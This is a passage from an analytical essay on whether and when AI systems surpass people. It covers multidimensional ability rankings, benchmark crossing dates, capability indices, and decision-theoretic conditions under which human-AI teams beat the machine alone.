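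Engelbart's pencil makes the distinction harder to apply. Someone who does long division with pencil and paper writes down the intermediate figures instead of remembering them, but most people would still say that she can do long division. Erler and Müller acknowledge that the *extended mind thesis*, on which things outside the head can be part of a person's mind, may challenge the usual view of calculators. Perhaps there is no sharp line between helping someone to do a task and doing it for her. But someone who copies an answer without understanding it has clearly had the task done for her.

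### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand any explanation that any other being could.

Deutsch argues in an interview with Patel (*David Deutsch*) that a brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory. A machine's only possible hardware advantages are therefore speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the same technology, to make their own thinking as fast.

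The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that aliens might understand concepts that we never could, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any special hardware needed for those concepts would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial part could do the same job in a human brain.

If Deutsch is right, people could have any kind of thought that a machine could. That would rule out one version of Vinge's "strongly" superhuman mind. But two minds capable of the same thoughts can perform very differently. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some cases would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. A machine that thought just as people do, but a million times faster, would beat an unaugmented person at almost any task with a time limit.

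The argument depends on people getting the extra speed and memory. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain easily or without limit. Even if it is possible, the faster machine may come first, and it would then be ahead until people catch up.

Patel also objected that people differ. He said that between 21% and 24% of Americans were at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey, unable to do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases such as brain damage, the obstacle is what people have learned and want to learn. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. This answer protects the claim about what people could do in principle, but the point at which machines surpass humans depends on what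 people actually do.

In *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his views, one participant questions even the claim about range. A universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no person has. If a theory is too big for anyone's memory, nobody can grasp it, so a limit on how much people can remember also limits what they can understand. Machines are finite too, though their limits may be looser.

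Deutsch's remedy would be to add more memory. With enough added hardware, though, most of the thinking might happen outside the original brain. That is very close to Vinge's idea that people joined closely enough to computers could become superhumanly intelligent, and they would surpass everyone else.

### The person who presses the button

A human-computer team can match a computer even if the person contributes nothing. Suppose a program at an insurance office writes 200 decisions a day, and an employee approves each one with a click and never changes any. The program has not surpassed the team, because the team's decisions are the program's decisions. But the firm could replace the employee with anybody else, or with an automatic clicker, and every customer would get the same letter. If this team still counted as human, then by the same reasoning humanity would be level with any superintelligence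 that it had built and could consult.

Licklider knew of systems like this in 1960. In some large computer centres, people mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as partnerships.

Deciding what a program is for is a matter of authority rather than ability. A defender of the team could reply that somebody still has to make that decision, but a couple who commission a house also set the architect's goals, and nobody concludes that they are better at architecture.

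Finding the right question takes ability, and Licklider hoped that computers would help people with that too. A scientist contributes if she chooses better problems than her program would have chosen, even if the program then solves them all. If a later program chooses better problems than she does, she may keep her authority over the laboratory, but the two of them together do no better science than the program would do alone.

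## The case that there are many crossings and no single scale

Critics of a single crossing point argue that people and machines each do some things better than the other. This would make it much harder to say which is better overall than when two rivals do one task with one score.

### Better at some tasks and worse at others

Two people with different heights can always be ranked by height, but they can't always be ranked by a list of abilities. If Ana scores 70 in French and 40 in physics, and Ben scores 50 and 60, neither is ahead in both subjects. A *partial order* is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. The usual partial order for abilities counts one mind as better than another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Two minds are *incomparable* if each is better at something.

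Suppose there are only three tasks, people score 50 on each, and engineers build three machines.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Repairs | Plain average | Average with 70% weight on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine A (2030) | 80 | 40 | 20 | 46.7 | 32 |
| Machine B (2035) | 95 | 60 | 35 | 63.3 | 47.75 |
| Machine C (2040) | 99 | 80 | 55 | 78 | 65.35 |

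Machine C beats people at everything. Machines A and B each beat people at some tasks and lose at others, so even users who agree on every score in the table can disagree about whether these machines have surpassed people, depending on how much weight they give each task. Machine B wins on two tasks out of three and on the plain average, which suggests a crossing in 2035. A landlord who mostly needs repairs might weight them at 0.7 and the other tasks at 0.15 each, which gives Machine B a score of 47.75 and moves the crossing to 2040. A statistics office that gives mathematics half the weight and the other tasks a quarter each would score Machine A at 55 and put the crossing in 2030.

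The scores still rule out some answers. If mathematics and writing have equal weights, people stay ahead of Machine B only when repairs count for more than about 65% of the total. As machines win more tasks by larger margins, people stay ahead under fewer weightings.

An index also needs a rule for combining scores. A plain average lets a great strength make up for a great weakness, which some designers don't want. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten abilities with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores together and so penalises lopsided machines. If Machine B had scored 20 at repairs instead of 35, its plain average would still be 58.3, well above people's 50, but its geometric mean would be 48.5, slightly below people's score.

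### How uneven machines are now

Today's machines have very uneven abilities. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions to make models fail, and dropped any group of questions if fewer than three in four people could answer its original version.

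Even so, the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. People working without tools got 90.8% right on the 136 original questions from which the team made the rest. On this rough comparison, the best models outscore a single person on a test built around earlier models' mistakes.

The team was more interested in reliability. It sorted the questions into groups of four close variants and credited a model with a group only if it answered every variant correctly in all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. No one tested people this way. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. But mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions. The same calculation would give GPT-6.2 Astra only about 70%,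 well below the 92.4% it scored.

People and models also had different weaknesses. People were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, at 76% and 77%, and most accurate on pictures, at 84%. Model accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematics to 83% on pictures. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so types that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. The team chose all the questions to make models fail, and people and models answered somewhat different sets, so only the order of the categories is informative.

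This unevenness is shrinking in the best models. On the strict measure of reliability, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71% on mathematics and 31% on pictures, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% and 90%. The gap between tasks is much wider when physical work is included. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

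Even a single task can have more than one crossing, depending on how much time is allowed. Margondai and colleagues also describe a test, reported in 2025, that gave AI systems and human experts the same AI research problems. With two hours to work, the best systems scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the systems. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks.

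### Several transitions in each field

If machines overtake people at different times on different tasks, it may be more useful to give each field its own history. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, divide each history into up to three periods:

- In the **human period**, people clearly outperform machines, although machines may start to help a little.
- In the **cyborg period**, people working with machines outperform both people alone and machines alone.
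- In the **AI period**, machines outperform people, and adding a person to the machine makes little difference or does harm.

In early 2023, the two thought that high-level decisions in organisations were still in the human period, that programming, visual art and trading were in the cyborg period, and that chess and Go had reached the AI period. They accepted that some fields might never reach the AI period and others might jump straight to it.

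Each field can therefore have two transitions, and neither has to come when a machine first beats an unaided person. That can happen in the middle of the cyborg period, when the machine is better than a person but a person still improves its work. In the imaginary example of the doctors, the program reads 85 scans in 100 correctly alone but only 80 when doctors work with it, so the field is already in the AI period. One comment under the post proposes dating the periods by whether the next dollar is better spent on people or on machines.

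Kulveit and Hadshar care about these dates mainly because the order of the two transitions could matter. If machines greatly improve people's ability to coordinate before they transform AI research, people might be able to bargain over limits on the power of AI systems. If machines transform AI research first, there may be no time to bargain. The average date of the two transitions would not show which comes first.

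The two still accept that it may make sense to speak of a single AI transition on the scale of all human history. A historian in the year 3000 might treat transitions spread over thirty years as one event, as people now do with the Industrial Revolution. Someone choosing a career during those thirty years would need to know the date of each transition.

### How long past crossings took

Human ability varies widely, so a machine can take a long time to go from beating beginners to beating champions. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, estimated this time for chess in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and for English draughts, Go, StarCraft and ImageNet (a test of naming what is in a photograph) in companion pages.

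| Task | Time from beginner to top human level |
|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years |
| English draughts | more than 33 years |
| Go | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | 3 years |

The estimates are rough. The chess figure of 49 years runs from 1957, when a program reportedly played like a beginner, to 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. The group could not find the original source for the 1957 rating. Ending the period with Deep Blue's 1997 match win over Kasparov would shorten it to 40 years, but winning one match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

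The ImageNet figure is short partly because hardly anyone has tried to become good at labelling photographs. The lower standard was the median score of five people (the researcher who wrote the page and some friends). The upper standard was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators. Chess has had many thousands of professionals and centuries of study, so its best players are much further ahead of beginners.

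The length of a crossing also depends heavily on where the count starts. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander points out that Go programs advanced in six months from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating an 18-time world champion. The same crossing took more than 30 years if counted from beginner level.

Recent crossings look faster. According to Margondai and colleagues, AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or passing experts in one to two years. When researchers published a test of graduate-level science questions in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. These periods start well above beginner level, so they can't be compared directly with the 49 years for chess.

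The longer machines take to cross the human range, the more the date they surpass humans depends on which humans they are compared with. In chess, machines passed champions half a century after they passed beginners. If machines now cross most of the human range in a few years, comparing them with top experts instead of average adults will change the date by only a few years.

### A single scale from theory

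One reply to the argument from many dimensions is that a single scale already exists. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score for every possible agent, human or machine. An agent's score is its average result on all the tasks that a computer could set and mark, with more weight on simpler tasks.

The simplicity of a task depends on the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The score is the sum over all tasks *t* of

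2^(−K(*t*)) × V(*t*)

where K(*t*) is the length of that program and V(*t*) is the agent's expected result. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a task with a description 10 bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

This ranks all agents on a single scale. But no computer can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, so switching languages can change which of two tasks counts for more. And the weights have little to do with what people value. The rules of noughts and crosses fit into a far shorter program than a description of a sick patient, so noughts and crosses would count for enormously more than medicine.

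Genewein and colleagues, whose team includes Legg and Hutter, use the score as a guide and don't try to calculate it. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the list to tasks of present or future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the theory's proofs. Someone would also have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, which is what the landlord and the statistics office disagreed about. They also note that the score may rise smoothly with computing power, given ideal programs, while the abilities of real systems remain uneven.

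### A single scale from test scores

A more practical method starts with tests that AI models have actually taken. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, stitches many such tests (*benchmarks*) into one scale. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The model's expected score is

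σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With a steepness of 1, a model two units above the difficulty would score about 88%, and a model one unit below it about 27%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both. Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

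Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the method would work badly if they didn't. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two are from different subject areas. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which may be testing the same thing. Human test results show a similar but usually weaker general factor, which IQ tests try to measure.

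Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also found a dominant factor, which accounted for 74.5% of the variation that twelve benchmarks shared. But this factor closely followed the models' release dates, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Removing the effect of date reduced the share to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could be zero. Several factors together also predicted models' scores on tests of professional work slightly better than a single index did, though the single index already explained 77% of the variation in those scores. The improvement disappeared under some statistical methods.

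Krakauer (2026) suggests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened. It explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. The first group contained eight models and the second contained four, which is too few to establish a trend.

Even a strong general factor among machines wouldn't settle how machines compare with people. People who run fast also tend to swim fast, so a single fitness score can rank people fairly well. But a seal is faster than a person in the water and slower on land, so the same score can't rank one against the other.

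Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had this problem when they added people to Epoch's scale. Their first attempt, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, used a single scale. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), they explain that a single number for each test-taker cannot account for the results. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse.

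They therefore gave each person and model four abilities, which predicted held-out scores much better than one. Each ability has its own crossing dates:

- **Scientific knowledge.** Models had already passed every group of people, including committees of experts. The team notes that these tests reward wide recall more than research ability.
- **Long tasks done independently.** Models were drawing level with skilled generalists in about September 2026, and the team projected that they would pass committees of experts by mid-2027.
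- **Abstract puzzles.** Models had probably passed the average person. The team expected them to reach experts in spring 2027 and pass the top performers by mid-2028.

The fourth ability, answering older test questions, has no forecast because nobody had given those tests to the newest models. The other dates are uncertain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and in four of their ten runs, models had not yet passed even the average person on abstract puzzles.

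If the main forecasts are right, the crossings are separate but only a few years apart, which would partly support both sides. No single date would be correct, but "the late 2020s" would be close for the kinds of work these tests measure.

Another problem with combining scores, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that current measures can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. In the formula above, the choice of S-shaped curve determines the distances between models, and other curves can fit the data equally well. Two well-known graphs of AI progress, one a nearly straight line and the other an exponential curve, could be the same graph with one axis stretched.

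Lewis's objection affects averages but not a crossing on a single test, because a crossing needs only an order. Suppose an equally reasonable way of marking mathematics kept everyone in the same order but gave Machine B 52 instead of 95. Machine B's plain average would fall from 63.3 to 49, and the same machine would no longer have surpassed people.

### Speed of learning instead of generality

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and three co-authors reject the search for general intelligence. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that even human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people very good at walking, seeing and handling objects, but left them bad at many other things. People don't notice these weaknesses because they mostly compare themselves with each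 other. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, but who plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The dispute over Deutsch's universal explainers is much the same.

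The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem. But the theorem treats all problems as equally likely, including the majority that have no learnable pattern. The real world has many patterns, and a method that is good at finding the common kinds can do well on a very wide range of real tasks, which is all that many people mean by "general".

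The paper proposes replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which could learn to exceed people at anything important they do and could also do useful things they can't. It measures progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is better than testing stored knowledge, because a system could pass those tests by memorising the answers.

Measuring speed of learning still leaves many dimensions to compare. A machine might learn a new board game faster than a teenager but take longer to learn to fold laundry. Which of them learns faster overall depends on how much weight someone gives each task. The definition avoids this choice only by requiring the machine to exceed people at *everything* important, and people would still have to agree on what is important.

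### Being ahead on everything

Good's definition needs no weights, because the machine has to win at every task. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use this idea in an economic model of firms that employ people, AI systems or both. Each worker has a level of skill at each task and a level of coordination, meaning how well it works with others. They describe four kinds of AI:

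- **Minimal AGI** is at least as good as the average person working alone, both in overall competence and in coordination.
- **Supercompetent AI** beats every person at every task, but still coordinates too badly for firms to gain by growing without limit.
- **Supercooperative AI** coordinates well enough for larger firms always to produce more per worker, but does not beat the best person at every task.
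- **Artificial superintelligence** beats every person at every task and in coordination, and coordinates well enough for firms to gain by growing without limit.

Supercompetent and supercooperative AI are incomparable, since each is better than the other at something. Superintelligence is above both on any weighting.

Requiring a machine to beat people at every task avoids the argument over weights, but people can still disagree about which tasks to list. Machine C beats people at mathematics, writing and repairs. If somebody adds cooking, at which it scores 30, it is no longer ahead on everything. Adding tasks can only delay the crossing or leave it where it was.

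Winning at every task can also be a stricter test than the situation requires. Imas and colleagues give an example in which coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so they measure its competence as the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills, which is low if either score is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5.

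A machine that scores 3 at both tasks has a competence of 3, which is higher than that of any of these specialists alone but lower than that of a firm that combines them. Adding copies of the machine does not raise its competence, because they all have the same weaknesses. If engineers improve it to 6 at both tasks, it is more competent than any mixture of coders and writers, but every specialist is still better than it at their own task. A customer who buys finished work from such firms could find that machines had surpassed people long before any machine beat the best coder or the best writer at their own task.

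## When a human adds to a machine, in theory

The imaginary doctors do worse with their program than it would do alone, because they overrule it too often. They are a counterexample to the dominance argument, that a team never does worse than the machine because it can copy the machine's answer. Theorists have worked out how well a team would do if it used its information perfectly, and what a real team would have to know to come close to that.

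### Why extra information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker

In 1967, two years after he defined the ultraintelligent machine, Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a similar argument in 1931.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have a disease and a doctor has to decide whom to treat. If she knows nothing else, her best policy is to treat nobody, which is right 60 times. Then a program flags 34 of the sick patients and 9 of the healthy ones, so she can choose a policy for each group. If she treats the 43 flagged patients and not the other 57, she is right 34 times in the first group and 51 times in the second, or 85 times in total.

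The core of the proof is that choosing a policy for each group can't be worse than choosing one for everybody, because she could still choose the same policy for both. The evidence helps unless the same policy is best in both groups, in which case it makes no difference. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought the result almost obvious because "the person is free to ignore the observation".

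By the theorem, a team can't expect to lose by adding the program's answer to the doctor's knowledge, or the doctor's knowledge to the program's answer. An ideal team therefore does at least as well, on average, as either the doctor or the program alone.

Good assumed that evidence takes almost no time, effort or money to collect and use. That is often false when the evidence comes from a person, who may need ten minutes to check an answer that a machine gives in a second. Wheeler adds other exceptions, such as when information hurts someone because other people react to it. Buyers who know that a car dealer can tell good used cars from bad ones may refuse to pay the price of a good one, so the dealer can lose sales because of what he knows. Wheeler also argues that free information can hurt people whose beliefs are ranges instead of single probabilities, such as a 10% to 90% chance that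 Germany wins the next World Cup.

A more serious problem for most teams is that the ideal decision-maker already knows how to interpret the evidence. To do the same, the doctor has to know how often the program flags sick patients and how often it flags healthy ones. If she also has her own opinion, she has to know how reliable the program is when its answer differs from hers.

### Knowing whom to trust on which cases

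*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if a person always follows a more accurate AI, it is unclear why she should be involved at all, except for ethical or legal reasons. To do better than the AI, she has to overrule it on the right occasions.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model this choice by sorting cases into types. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Unaided doctors are wrong by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is wrong by 0.5. Patients fall into two equally common types, and the table shows average errors for two possible situations.

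| | Doctor | Algorithm | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A, first type | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Situation A, second type | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| **Situation A, average** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.53** |
| Situation B, first type | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Situation B, second type | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| **Situation B, average** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.45** |

In both situations, the team gives 75% of the weight to whichever partner is better at that type of patient. It beats the algorithm only in situation B, where the partners' strengths differ more. With better judgement about which partner to rely on, the team could also have beaten the algorithm in situation A. If it had relied entirely on the better partner for each type, its average error would have been 0.425.

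Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy is impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type of case. It is also impossible if the team gives the doctor the same weight on every type, because the team's average error then falls between 0.5 and 0.75.

Both results assume that the team's error on each type of case lies between the errors of its members, which rules out mistakes that cancel out. If a doctor guesses that a patient weighs 90 kilograms, a program guesses 110, and the true weight is 100, the average of the two guesses is right. So a machine that is better than people at every type of case could still benefit from a person who makes different mistakes.

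Under the same assumption, a team with synergy has to do worse than the unaided doctor on some patients. If it did better on every type of patient, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and synergy would be impossible. In situation B, the average error for the second type of patient rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team, even though the hospital makes smaller errors overall.

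### How much of the machine's knowledge is new

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the *value* of a signal, such as an AI's recommendation, as the amount by which it would reduce the average error of someone who used it perfectly. The signal's usefulness to a team depends on its *added* value, which is how much it improves on what the person already knows. This can be almost nothing even when the AI is very accurate by itself, or large when the AI is nearly useless by itself.

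Their example of the second possibility is a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy people. In a population of 100,000, each flags 70 of the 100 sick people and 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones. A single flag therefore means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment.

If the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, they both flag 49 of the sick people and only about 10 of the healthy ones. Someone flagged by both then has an 83.1% chance of being sick. That is high enough to justify treatment, although neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's would be enough on its own.

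Now suppose the doctor and the AI look at the same X-ray and make the same mistakes because of the same shadows, so they always flag the same people. The second flag adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes the AI's flag is independent will put the chance at 83.1% and treat the flagged patients, about 15 in 16 of whom are healthy.

This mistake is called *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent when they are partly based on the same evidence, so that the shared evidence counts twice. The damage depends on the *overlap*, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

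The team's result therefore has two parts:

improvement over the human alone = added value of the AI's signal − cost of misusing it

This equation is exact for squared error and some related measures. The loss from misuse is the average squared distance between the team's decision and the one an ideal team would make with the same signals. If that loss is greater than the added value, the person would do better without the AI. Good's theorem still holds for ideal decision-makers, but an accurate signal can make a real decision-maker's choices worse.

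### A worked example

In Amin and colleagues' model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging a set of cues, such as test results. The strength of evidence is measured by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. If the starting assumption has precision 1, adding evidence with precision *p* reduces the average squared error to 1/(1 + *p*).

Suppose each cue has a precision of 0.1 and the person has 20 cues, for a total precision of 2. Her error when she works alone is 1/3. The overlap is 0.4, so she already has 40% of whatever cues the AI has. The AI improves by collecting more cues from the same sources. Amin and colleagues show that this would leave the overlap about the same.

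A *naive team* neglects the overlap. It averages the starting assumption, the person's estimate and the AI's estimate, and weights each by its precision. If the AI's precision is *a*, the three precisions add up to T = 3 + *a*, and the naive team's error is

1/T + 2 × 0.4 × *a*/T²

The first part is the error the team would have if the two estimates shared no evidence, and the second is the penalty for overlap. An *ideal team* gives each estimate the best possible weight. Its error is 1/(3 + *n*), where *n* is the precision of what is new in the AI's estimate:

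*n* = (1 − 0.4)² / (1/*a* − 0.4²/2)

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Naive team | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.188 | 0.167 |

When the AI's precision is 2, it is as good as the person, and even the naive team does clearly better than either alone. The AI alone beats the naive team once its precision passes about 3.6, a level called the *automation threshold*.

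At a precision of 4, the AI has 40 cues. The person has 16 of the same cues and only 4 that the AI lacks. An ideal team would give the AI's estimate 69% of the weight, hers 11%, and the starting assumption the rest. The naive team gives her estimate 29%, because it treats her evidence as separate from the AI's when most of it is already in the AI's estimate.

The AI's signal would reduce her error by 0.138 if she used it perfectly, but she loses 0.013 of that reduction by misusing it. Her own knowledge could improve on the AI's estimate by only 0.005, so the misuse makes the team less accurate than the AI alone.

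At a precision of 5, the AI has 50 cues, including all 20 of hers, so an ideal team would give her estimate no weight. By Good's theorem, the team still does at least as well as the AI, but it no longer does better. If her time has any value, using the AI alone is better.

Even the ideal team sees only the partners' two estimates, not the cues behind them. At a precision of 4, the partners have 44 different cues between them, and pooling all 44 would reduce the error from 0.195 to 0.185.

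### Whether talking it over helps

People and machines often can't pool their evidence directly. A doctor may notice a patient's mood or smell and have no good way to enter it into a program. But the doctor and the program can exchange predictions and revise them in turn until they agree.

Two people can agree without combining what they know. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Alice can see one switch and Bob the other, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Both say there is a 50% chance that the light is on, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other. If they had told each other the positions of their switches, they would have known whether the light was on.

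This is a version of an example in *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which also proves a more encouraging result. Using the paper's methods, two partners revise their predictions over a few rounds on each case and learn from the correct answers over many cases. The pair eventually does about as well as the best of a chosen family of rules that use both partners' evidence.

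The guarantee holds only if, whenever the combined evidence would allow a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one partner can beat that guess with their own evidence. The two switches don't meet this condition, because neither is useful without the other. The method also requires each partner to learn systematically from past exchanges, which a doctor doesn't do if she glances at a program's answer once and then makes up her mind.

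### No safe rule for combining two opinions

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, for yes-or-no questions, no useful rule can safely combine two opinions without information about how they overlap.

They assume that both partners are *calibrated*, meaning that 70% of the cases to which a partner gives a 70% chance turn out positive. The rule for combining the partners' predictions uses only their two probabilities. They show that any rule that never does worse than the *less* accurate partner, whatever the cases are like, must in effect always follow the same partner, except that it may follow the other when that one is completely certain.

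Their method of proof suggests an example in which a doctor and a program each estimate the chance that a patient is sick, and the team treats anyone for whom the two estimates average above 50%.

| Patients | Condition | Doctor | Program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | healthy | 40% | 62.5% | 51.25% |
| 20 | sick | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 50 | sick | 100% | 62.5% | 81.25% |

The team treats all 100 patients and is right in 70 cases. The program alone would also be right in 70, and the doctor alone in 80. In a second group of 100 patients, the doctor's and the program's estimates are swapped. Over all 200, each partner alone is right 150 times and the team only 140. Following whichever partner is more confident also gives 140.

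Together, the two partners have enough information to diagnose every patient correctly. Whenever one estimates 40% and the other 62.5%, the patient is healthy. A team could learn this from good records of past cases, but not from the two percentages alone, even though both are calibrated.

The exception for certainty works well here. A team that follows the doctor unless the program is certain gets 170 right. Peng and colleagues suggest that a hospital could put one partner in charge and ask the other only to catch obvious mistakes. But the second partner has to be certain, because even a calibrated estimate of 95% may be badly wrong in the cases where the two disagree.

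Under the theorem, no such rule is safe in every situation, but a particular rule might still do well in most. Teams can also avoid this limit by learning from past cases, or by having partners whose mistakes are independent, as in the rare-disease example. The theorem applies only when accuracy is measured by counting right and wrong answers. When people measure squared error instead, the average of two estimates is never worse than the less accurate one.

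A team can still safely match the machine by always copying it. To have a chance of doing better, it has to overrule the machine sometimes, and that risk is worth taking only if the team knows something about when the machine goes wrong.

### Broken legs and the dominance trap

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic reason to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Meehl thought such cases were uncommon, and that people who look for them may find too many.

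*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this idea into a formal condition. "Broken leg" cases exist if the person is sometimes right when the machine misses a disease and sometimes right when it raises a false alarm. But synergy also requires the team to recognise these cases.

Suppose a team made up of a person and a machine accepts any answer the two agree on. Compared with the machine alone, the team gains a correct answer each time it rightly sides with the person and loses one each time it wrongly sides with them. It therefore beats the machine only if it is right more often than wrong when it sides with the person against the machine. Campagner and colleagues call this condition *Human Correction*. *Algorithmic Correction* is the same condition for cases where the team sides with the machine against the person.

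They prove that a team of this kind has synergy if and only if it meets both conditions. If the machine is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is sufficient, because Algorithmic Correction follows from it. If the team sometimes rejects answers that both partners agree on, it needs enough good corrections to make up for any correct answers it rejects.

These conditions are close to simple accounting. They can't predict whether a new team will have synergy, but a hospital can use them to decide what to count. Campagner and colleagues did this count in seven sets of clinical data. In the three where doctors were slightly more accurate than the program, the team was more accurate than either. In the four where the program was more accurate, the team did worse than the program alone because the doctors failed the Human Correction test.

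Campagner and colleagues call this a *dominance trap*. They suggest that a program with a strong advantage discourages people from correcting it, so the team misses the broken legs. Their counts point to a different explanation. In one of the four, radiologists looked at knee scans with help from a simulated program. When the radiologists had been right and the program was wrong, they kept their answer 202 times and switched to the program's 21 times. When they had been wrong and the program was right, they kept their answer 238 times and switched 46 times.

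These radiologists kept their own answers most of the time, whether or not those answers were right, so they weren't too deferential. The same was true in the other three sets. The better a program is compared with its users, the more often it is right when they disagree, and the more accuracy they lose by habitually keeping their own answers. A team can therefore fall into the trap without anyone becoming less willing to correct the program.

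### Where the threshold falls

The automation threshold in the worked example applies only to one task and one way of working together. If the same people learned to allow for shared evidence, the AI would only match them at a precision of 5, instead of passing them at 3.6.

The threshold also falls as the overlap grows. With the same person and the same naive way of combining estimates, the AI alone beats the team once its precision passes about 6.4 if the overlap is 0.2, or about 2.6 if it is 0.6. If the overlap is above five sixths, the naive team never beats both partners, so the AI is the best choice as soon as it passes the unaided person.

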